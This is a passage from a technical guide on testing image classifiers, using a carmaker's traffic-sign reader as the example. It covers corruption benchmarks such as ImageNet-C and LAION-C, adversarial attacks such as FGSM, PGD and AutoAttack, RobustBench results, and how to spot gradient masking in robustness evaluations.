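ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has a flip probability of 15.6% when the image scale changes. In a sequence of 31 frames, its label would change between four and five times on average. This matters for the sign reader because a sign appears larger in the picture as the car approaches.

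Flip probability measures how stable the label is, not whether it is correct. It also ranks classifiers differently from the mCE. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%), but its label flips less often. The carmaker should therefore report both flip probability and accuracy.

### Training on something close to the test

Developers can obey the ban on training with the test corruptions yet defeat its purpose by training with a different distortion that looks much the same. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on small pictures with various distortions and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Some had trained on pictures made by overlaying shifted and otherwise moved copies of the same picture, which looks rather like blur. These classifiers did far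 better than those that had trained on colour changes.

To measure this similarity, they described each distortion by the average change it causes in a network's internal features, then calculated the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training distortions. Across 512 combinations of training distortions, a shorter distance was generally associated with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

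Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to see how much of the published progress came from such similarity. They made 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like the original 15, keeping the overall difficulty about the same for a classifier with standard training.

| How ResNet-50 was trained | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1 | 57.7 |
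| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple distortions) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage over standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half. Models that did not rely mainly on such distortions showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions do not seem harder in general.

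Training on fog still makes sense because fog is part of the operating domain, and leaving it out would make the car less safe. But after such training, a good fog score is evidence about fog of that kind, not about disturbances nobody has listed. If the same program makes the fog for training and testing, the classifier may also learn the program's quirks. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting the corruption types into dissimilar validation and test sets. The carmaker's test team could do this by keeping a few types hidden from the developers.

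### When the training data come from the web

Developers of recent models often cannot say which corruptions their training data contain. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that a model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because the corruptions are familiar, not because it can handle new ones. This is plausible given how few examples Mintun and colleagues needed, but retraining a model without those pictures would provide stronger evidence.

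LAION-C, proposed as a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with small patches from other pictures. The other three shift strips of the picture sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities, and the images are sorted into 16 broad labels, such as "dog" and "boat". LAION-C is further from the LAION dataset than ImageNet-C is (about 70 compared with 40) on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

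A benchmark can also be hard because its distortions have destroyed the information needed to identify the object. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one model on the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so most of those pictures still contain that information. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a label.

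| Accuracy (%) | All six distortions | Mosaic | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 93.6 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models that accept images. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. One model's overall score is also uncertain by about five points, because the paper's tables give two conflicting sets of results for it on geometric shapes and patches.

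The strongest models beat the best person overall, but they may not be better at recognising the object itself. At the highest intensity, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models rely on what remains of the background. A traffic-sign classifier that inferred "stop sign" from the appearance of the junction could do well on such a test and still fail when someone puts up a different sign there.

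LAION-C can help the carmaker choose a base model. Its results are poor evidence for the claim about fog, because it tests models on distortions such as mosaics of other photographs, which fog doesn't produce.

### More realistic pictures

Other researchers have tried to make the corruptions more like what a camera records. ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud texture, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) adds this effect by using a separate network to estimate how far away each part of a photograph is. A program then uses the distances to add fog or to put the near or far parts out of focus. The version of ImageNet made this way is called ImageNet-3DCC. Errors in the estimated distances cause errors in the fog.

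Dünkel and colleagues generated their test images from scratch with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They trained a small add-on for each of 14 changes, such as snow or a cartoon style, and for each of 100 ImageNet labels. Raising the strength of the snow add-on from 0 to 2.5 gradually adds snow while keeping the scene similar, so a tester can find the strength at which a classifier first mislabels the image. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but most failures in the cartoon style occurred at a strength of about 1.5. The ranking of classifiers could also change with strength. In the painting style, one vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength, a change that averaging across strengths would hide. At the highest strength, averaged over all 14 changes, ResNet-50 labelled 72% of images correctly and a large DINOv2 model from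 Meta labelled 86% correctly.

The generator also makes mistakes. As the snow gets heavier, a picture of a fox may stop looking like a fox, and a classifier is then marked wrong for reasonably not labelling it "fox". Dünkel and colleagues checked a set of snow and cartoon pictures partly by hand and found that about 29% of those at the highest strength no longer clearly showed the right object. They built an automatic filter that removes 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones. An alternative filter caught about as many bad pictures but removed 36% of the good ones. Many of these were hard to classify, so removing them made the classifier look more robust than it was.

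After filtering, people found three mislabelled pictures in a random sample of 300. That 1% is an average over all corruption strengths, so the rate at the highest strength may be worse. A carmaker with a 98% pass mark could not ignore a 1% rate, because label errors alone would use up half of the 2% error it can accept.

Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of object and tested it on real and generated weather. It correctly labelled 70% of the real photographs with snow, 66% of those with rain and 63% of those with fog, though there were only 24 fog photographs. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and remained above its real-weather accuracy even at the highest strength. The researchers think the real photographs were harder for reasons other than the weather, such as lower image quality. The generated weather may also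 have been too mild, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### A corruption test for the sign reader

The carmaker can start from the ImageNet-C list, but it should choose its own corruptions by considering what could degrade the image at each stage between the sign and the classifier.

| Where the damage happens | Corruption | How to set the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Fog, rain | Measured visibility and rainfall |
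| Lens | Dust | Dirty lenses on cars that come in for service |
| Exposure | Motion blur | Speed of the car and exposure time |
| Sensor | Noise at night | Test shots in the dark with the production camera |
| Processing | Shrinking, compression | Settings in the car's software |

The tests omit frost on the lens because the operating domain excludes icy lenses, as well as frosted glass and elastic stretching because nothing in this camera causes them.

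"Severity 3" has no physical meaning, so the carmaker should replace the five levels with quantities it can measure. By the usual meteorological definition, visibility is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. In even fog with visibility $V$, a sign at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $0.05^{d/V}$ of its contrast. With 100 metres' visibility, this comes to about 41% at 30 metres and 17% at 60 metres. Similarly, if a car drives straight ahead at speed $v$ past a sign that is $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead, the sign smears sideways by roughly

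$$\frac{F\,X\,v\,t}{Z^2}$$

pixels, where $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $t$ the exposure time. For a sign 4 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead, a speed of 25 metres per second, a focal length of 1,500 pixels and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the blur is about 4 pixels.

The carmaker then has to check the simulation against real pictures. It could photograph signs in real fog of known visibility, photograph the same signs from the same places on a clear day, and add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear pictures. If the classifier gets 98% right in simulated fog and 94% in real fog, the simulation is probably too mild, since the signs and viewpoints are the same. This comparison does not show how well such scores predict performance on other natural changes.

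Matching the real and simulated pictures by a standard image-quality score would be quicker but much less reliable. In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) made 1.25 million degraded versions of ImageNet pictures and compared seven such scores with the performance of 40 classifiers. The best score had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with classifier performance, and SSIM, a common one, had 0.30. They also found that damage to the object reduced the classifiers' performance much more than damage to the background, so when the carmaker simulates dust on the lens, some of the specks should land on the sign.

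People should also look at the corrupted pictures, without knowing the correct label and with limited time, as in the LAION-C experiment. If most of them can't read a sign, the carmaker should put the picture in a separate group and report the classifier's results for that group too. Deleting the picture would hide a situation that drivers will meet, and the checkerboard results show that a classifier can sometimes read what people can't. The carmaker should sort the pictures before running the classifier, so that it can't discard the failures as "unreadable".

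The report should give the accuracy for each type of corruption at each severity, and the result for the worst type as well as the mean. An average over corruptions can hide a failure on one of them, just as an average over all 43 signs can hide a failure on one sign. When samples are small, the lowest of many results will partly reflect bad luck, so the carmaker may need to repeat the test that gave the worst result with new pictures.

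When the carmaker combines corruptions, it has to apply them in the order they occur. Rain falls in front of the camera, motion blurs the image during the exposure, the sensor adds noise, and the software compresses the result. If a program added the noise before the blur, the blur would smooth much of the noise away and make the picture easier to classify than a real one. The file format can also add compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each picture has a little compression on top of its named corruption. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, without this extra compression, and warn that the difference can change the results. The carmaker should therefore save its test pictures exactly as the car does.

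## Generating adversarial examples

Unlike the fog and blur tests, a test of the carmaker's attack claim needs a search for the most damaging change to each picture. Even if an attacker could only raise each value by 8/255, lower it by 8/255 or leave it alone, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels would allow $3^{150{,}528}$ combinations, far too many to try. The strongest attacks therefore use the classifier's own calculations to decide which values to change, and in which direction. (Stickers, the other half of the carmaker's claim, need physical tests.)

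### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker needs a number that shows how close the classifier is to an error. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax score for the correct label. A stop sign that scores 0.93 for "stop sign" has a loss of 0.07, and one that scores 0.48 has a loss of 0.73. While the loss is below 0.69, the correct label has more than half the total score, so the output can't be wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation with limits:

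$$\max_{x'}\;L(x',y)\quad\text{such that}\quad\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d$$

The altered picture $x'$ may differ from the original $x$ by at most the budget, and each of its $d$ values must be a valid brightness.

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which measures how fast the loss rises with each value in the picture. One forward pass through the network produces the scores, and one backward pass then produces all 150,528 components of the gradient.

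### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, changes the picture once:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Each pixel value goes up by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is positive and down by $\varepsilon$ if its slope is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within the L∞ budget would raise it more.

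The individual effects are tiny, but they add up. If every slope had a size of 0.001, a budget of 8/255 would raise the loss by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, and the stop sign's score would fall from 0.93 to below 0.01. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the loss by only about 0.01. This helps explain why a classifier can correctly classify an image with visible noise and still fail on a change that a person can't see.

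FGSM uses the slopes at the original picture, but the slopes change as the picture changes, so one large step may miss an error that several smaller steps would find. FGSM is especially unreliable for testing classifiers trained on FGSM examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes classifiers trained this way with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. They labelled 75% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but a stronger attack reduced their robust accuracy to zero.

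### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. For an L∞ budget, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Consider a pixel value of 100/255 with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and a step of 2/255. The value may range from 92/255 to 108/255. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, here 103/255. With invented slopes, the first six steps might look like this, in units of 1/255:

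| Step | Sign of the slope | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | − | 104 | 104 |

The slope changes sign after the fourth step because the rest of the picture has changed too. If the slope was positive at the original picture, FGSM would have set this value to 108 and left it there. A value that starts at 252 can only range from 244 to 255, because 255 is the brightest possible value.

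With an L2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself. If the total change $\delta$ then has an L2 norm above $\varepsilon$, the projection shrinks it by multiplying it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. Attack programs usually treat pixel values as continuous, but ordinary image files store only discrete values. If the real attacker would have to save the image in such a file, the tester should round the pixel values to those the file can store and check that the classifier still mislabels the image.

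### Four attacks together: AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on settings the tester must choose. Croce and Hein blame two of them, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, for many inflated robustness scores.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not increased since. After halving, it continues from the picture with the highest loss so far.

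The trouble with cross-entropy is that very confident classifiers can have slopes that a computer rounds to zero. If a network's raw scores before softmax are 9, 5 and 1, multiplying them all by 100 leaves the label unchanged but can make the slopes vanish. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, avoids this:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. In the example, the ratio is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. Across 43 classifiers, switching from cross-entropy to this loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, whereas switching from the best version of PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by 1 to 2 points.

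AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break:

| Attack | Method | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Aims in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps |
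| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using only the scores | Up to 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

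AutoAttack remains stronger than plain PGD on more recent classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. All four classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
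|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The difference between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is less than two points for the two strongest classifiers, but it can be much larger. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Catastrophic Overfitting* has a robust accuracy of 51% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42% under AutoAttack. A carmaker with a pass mark of 45% would accept this classifier if it tested with PGD but reject it if it tested with AutoAttack.

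### The smallest change that works

PGD and most of AutoAttack look for an error within a fixed budget, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A common method is to shrink the budget after each success and enlarge it after each failure.

The advantage is that one run yields the whole robustness curve. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest successful change found for picture $x$, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of pictures with $d(x)>\varepsilon$. Imagine five stop signs, one of which the classifier gets wrong without any attack, while the others need changes of 3, 6, 9 and 14 steps of 1/255:

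| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A better attack may find smaller changes, so further searching can lower this curve but never raise it. Testers can also get a rough curve by running AutoAttack at several budgets, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does with 1,024 images.

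To compare attacks fairly, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, count every forward and backward pass as a query and give each attack the same maximum. Counting steps would be misleading, because some attacks make several passes per step. They also combine all the attacks by keeping the smallest change that any of them found for each picture. An attack's optimality score compares its curve with this combined one:

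$$\xi=\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

$A$ is the area under the attack's curve, $A^{*}$ the area under the combined curve, $\rho_0$ the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. For the five stop signs, $\rho_0\varepsilon_0$ is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. If the combined curve is based on the changes of 3, 6, 9 and 14, $A^{*}$ is 6.4. An attack that needed changes of 4, 7, 10 and 14 has an area of 7.0, so its score is (11.2 − 7.0)/(11.2 − 6.4) = 4.2/4.8, or about 0.88.

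Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Different implementations of the same attack could give quite different results, and five contained programming errors. Many also return the last picture they tried even if an earlier one was better. The carmaker should therefore record the software and version it used as well as the attack's name.

### Attacks that use only the outputs

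A black-box attacker can't calculate the classifier's gradients and has to work from its answers. In a score-based attack, the attacker also sees the classifier's scores. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares in the picture and keeps a change if the scores move toward the attacker's goal. Reznik and colleagues used a different score-based search to make pictures on which two classifiers disagree. Their search tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, so one picture can take 11,000 evaluations.

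A decision-based attack uses only the final label. The attacker could start with a picture that the classifier labels "speed limit" and move it towards the photograph of the stop sign. Ten queries, each halving the gap, locate the point where the label changes to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then has to find a nearer point where the label is still wrong, which takes many more queries because each one returns only a label. Such attacks make poor robustness tests on their own. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that even RayS, then among the best attacks of this kind, tended to overestimate robust accuracy.

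Hiding a classifier's gradients gives it some protection. Croce and Hein measured 63.4% accuracy on clean images for one adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. With perturbations limited to 4/255, Square Attack, which used the classifier's scores and 5,000 queries per image but no gradients, reduced accuracy to 46.8%. The full AutoAttack set reduced it to 27.6%, so Square Attack alone succeeded on fewer than half as many images.

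At ten uploads a second, an attacker can send an identity service 5,000 queries in just over eight minutes. With a limit of 100 uploads per account per day, the same queries take 50 days, but only one day for an attacker with 50 accounts. The service should therefore also look for long series of nearly identical pictures from different accounts. Returning only the label would make the attacker's search harder. Neither measure helps much against an attacker who builds a substitute classifier and sends only the finished picture. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transferred between classifiers, although those made on robust classifiers transferred poorly to ordinary ones. The carmaker can't rely on query limits, since anyone who has copied the classifier from a car can query it without restriction.

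### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its L∞ perturbation budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under an L2 budget of 0.5. The organisers run the evaluation separately from the developers.

They exclude classifiers whose slopes are zero almost everywhere, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Such features often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. This could affect the carmaker, because the less precise arithmetic on the car's chip may flatten the slopes. The carmaker can generate the adversarial examples on the full-precision version of the classifier and then run them on the chip as well.

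AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three white-box attacks have finished, because an attack with less information about the classifier should not do better. One classifier's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack found 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for most of the drop below the other attacks' result. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered this to 7.4%. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each classifier.

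Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders as of July 2026:

| Pictures | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

All three classifiers use MeanSparse, a method that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) apply after adversarial training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. It raised the L∞ records from 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet. The leaderboard had no classifier newer than 2024, and its top results are not always the best published. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on over a billion web images and beat the previous L∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. If that record was the same 59.56%, their classifier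 reached about 71%.

Given these numbers, the carmaker's pass mark of 90% at 8/255 looks very ambitious. Road signs may be easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images, because their designers made them easy to tell apart, but the carmaker should run a trial before promising that figure. Adversarial training also tends to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary classifiers with the same architecture. With a similar loss, the sign reader would fail its corruption claim, which requires 98% accuracy in fog.

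### Testing without choosing a single budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make three objections to running AutoAttack at one perturbation budget. Robustness curves can cross, so the classifier that is better at one budget may be worse at another, and the choice of norm adds to the problem. AutoAttack also doesn't show how much further a better attack could lower the measured robustness. Finally, its settings are fixed, so testers can't shorten the run when computing time is limited or use extra time to get a tighter result.

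The attack pool combines seven minimum-norm attacks with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. The attack frontier is the curve built from the smallest successful change that any of these attacks found for each picture. It is the lowest robustness estimate that this pool can produce.

Running the whole pool of attacks takes many queries, so a program selects a set that needs fewer, called an ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that most improves the average optimality score per query, until it reaches the query limit. For L∞ and 4,000 queries per picture, it assigned 800 queries to an attack called FMN and 3,200 to two minimum-norm versions of Auto-PGD. The ensembles for 8,000 and 12,000 queries extend the smaller ones, so a tester can stop early and continue later.

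Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 robust classifiers and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. The table shows the number of these 13 classifiers on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 8,000 | Whole curve, 12,000 | Standard budget only, 12,000 |
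|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The L2 result is the most impressive, because AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image on these classifiers. At the standard L2 budget, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower under the 12,000-query ensembles than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble.

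AutoAttack was still 0.2 points better on average at the standard L∞ budget. The comparison of whole curves is somewhat biased towards the ensembles, because the program selected them for that purpose and the researchers had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for the carmaker's test at 8/255, while the ensembles seem better for L2 and for drawing curves.

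An optimality score near 100% only partly resolves the second objection. It shows that the ensemble does almost as well as the whole pool, but a stronger attack outside the pool could still lower the curve. The pool also contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so it is unsuitable for classifiers that hide their gradients.

There is strong evidence that classifiers' robustness rankings depend on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places. When they varied the L∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. In their tests, only one pair of classifiers reversed order above the standard L∞ budget.

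Changing the norm can matter even more. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first for L∞ was in the bottom half for L0, L1 and L2. Another classifier, trained against L1 attacks, ranked in the top three for L0, L1 and L2 but 16th for L∞. These rankings use a score that compares the area under a classifier's curve with the area under a "defence frontier", the curve of a hypothetical classifier that is as robust on each picture as the best real classifier for that picture. With this score, there is no need to choose one budget, but it averages over budgets that may not matter for a particular use.

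### Choosing the norm, budget, pictures and computing time

The choice of norm should depend on the threat model. L∞ suits the carmaker's repeatable test of faint changes, while L0 better represents an attacker who can alter only a few pixels. Because the rankings differ so much, the carmaker should also test at least one norm that the developers didn't train against.

A robustness evaluation should include the full curve of results across perturbation budgets, alongside the result at the budget in its claim. That budget must be small enough that a person would still give every altered picture its original label, or the test will count reasonable answers as errors. Budgets also don't carry over between picture sizes. A budget of 8/255 is usually a harder test on a larger picture because the attacker has more values to change.

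At a robust accuracy of around 60%, the margin of error is about three points either way with 1,000 pictures and about one point with 10,000. Using fewer attacks and pictures may also change the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and a reduced set of attacks, and its scores were about half a point above those on RobustBench. To support the carmaker's claim of 90%, a test on 1,000 stop signs can have at most 84 failures, including signs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. A classifier at exactly 90% would have so few failures just under 5% of the time. The limit of 84 allows for chance in the choice of signs but not for a weak attack.

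Testing two attacks on the same images makes it possible to detect smaller differences between them. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), across four robust ImageNet classifiers, a new L0 attack succeeded on 90 images where an older attack failed, and failed on 60 where the older one succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

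The computing time is practical for a classifier of this size. If the carmaker's hardware can make 2,000 passes a second, an ensemble with 12,000 queries per picture takes 100 minutes for 1,000 stop signs and about three days for all 43 types of sign. To save time when comparing candidate classifiers, the carmaker can start with 4,000 queries per picture. If a candidate's curve is already below the current classifier's 12,000-query curve at every budget, the carmaker can reject it without running more queries, because they cannot raise the curve.

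## Judging whether an adversarial test was strong enough

Suppose the carmaker attacks 1,000 stop signs with a budget of 8/255 and the classifier gets 60 wrong, well under the limit of 84. The classifier may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak to find more errors. The measured 94% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as in any attack test, so the carmaker needs to know how far below it the true value could be.

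Random trials are unlikely to reveal rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Attacks do better because they use the gradient to search for errors, but this works only if the gradient leads to them.

### Gradient masking

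Gradient masking means that a classifier has errors that an attacker can't find by following its slopes. For example, the sign reader's software might round every pixel value to the nearest sixteenth before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to move in, so it stays where it started and the test gives a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

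The rounding has not made the classifier safer. A budget of 8/255 (0.0314) is just enough to push any value past its nearest rounding threshold, which is at most 0.03125 away. The rounded value then changes by 1/16 (0.0625), about twice the budget.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three causes of masking and a way round each:

| Problem | Typical cause | Remedy |
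|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong slopes | Rounding, numerical errors | Run the real classifier forwards, but use a smooth approximation of the troublesome step when calculating slopes (BPDA) |
| Random slopes | Random changes to the picture or network | Average the slopes over many random draws (EOT) |
| Vanishing or exploding slopes | Long chains of repeated calculation | Rewrite the problem so that the slopes bypass the chain |

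For the sign reader, BPDA would calculate the slopes as if rounding left each value unchanged. To see why averaging helps, suppose a classifier picks one of four filters at random, and the slopes for one pixel under those filters are +4, +2, −1 and −1. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but an attacker who looks at a single draw will darken it half the time.

Developers can mask gradients without meaning to. A typical case is the classifiers trained on FGSM examples, which lost all their robust accuracy under a stronger attack.

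### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly, so checking for them can reveal a faulty attack. Most of these checks come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last two come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD | The one-step attack finds more errors |
| Compare black-box with white-box attacks | The black-box attack finds errors that the white-box attack missed |
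| Try 100,000 random changes to a picture | Random changes find an error where the gradient attack failed |
| Increase the budget | The number of errors hardly rises |
| Allow an unlimited budget | Some pictures survive |
| Double the number of steps | The number of errors rises noticeably |
| Attack an undefended copy of the classifier | The attack fails there too |

PGD, a many-step attack, can reach any change to an image that FGSM, a one-step attack, can reach. If FGSM has a higher success rate, PGD's search has probably got stuck. The comparison with black-box attacks should be made image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may fool the classifier on different images.

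That check also works with a limited budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives grey a single label, so if the 43 types of sign are equally common in the test, its robust accuracy can't exceed 1/43, or 2.3%. If a test measures 30% robust accuracy at this budget, it has certainly missed changes that fool the classifier.

Passing every check does not prove that the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably satisfy their whole checklist.

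### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers had claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The stronger of the other two, adversarial training with PGD, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

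In their guide, Carlini and colleagues mainly advise evaluators to use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence being tested. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough either, because their designers tuned them on older defences. This also applies to AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool.

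Developers took the advice, but often applied it poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

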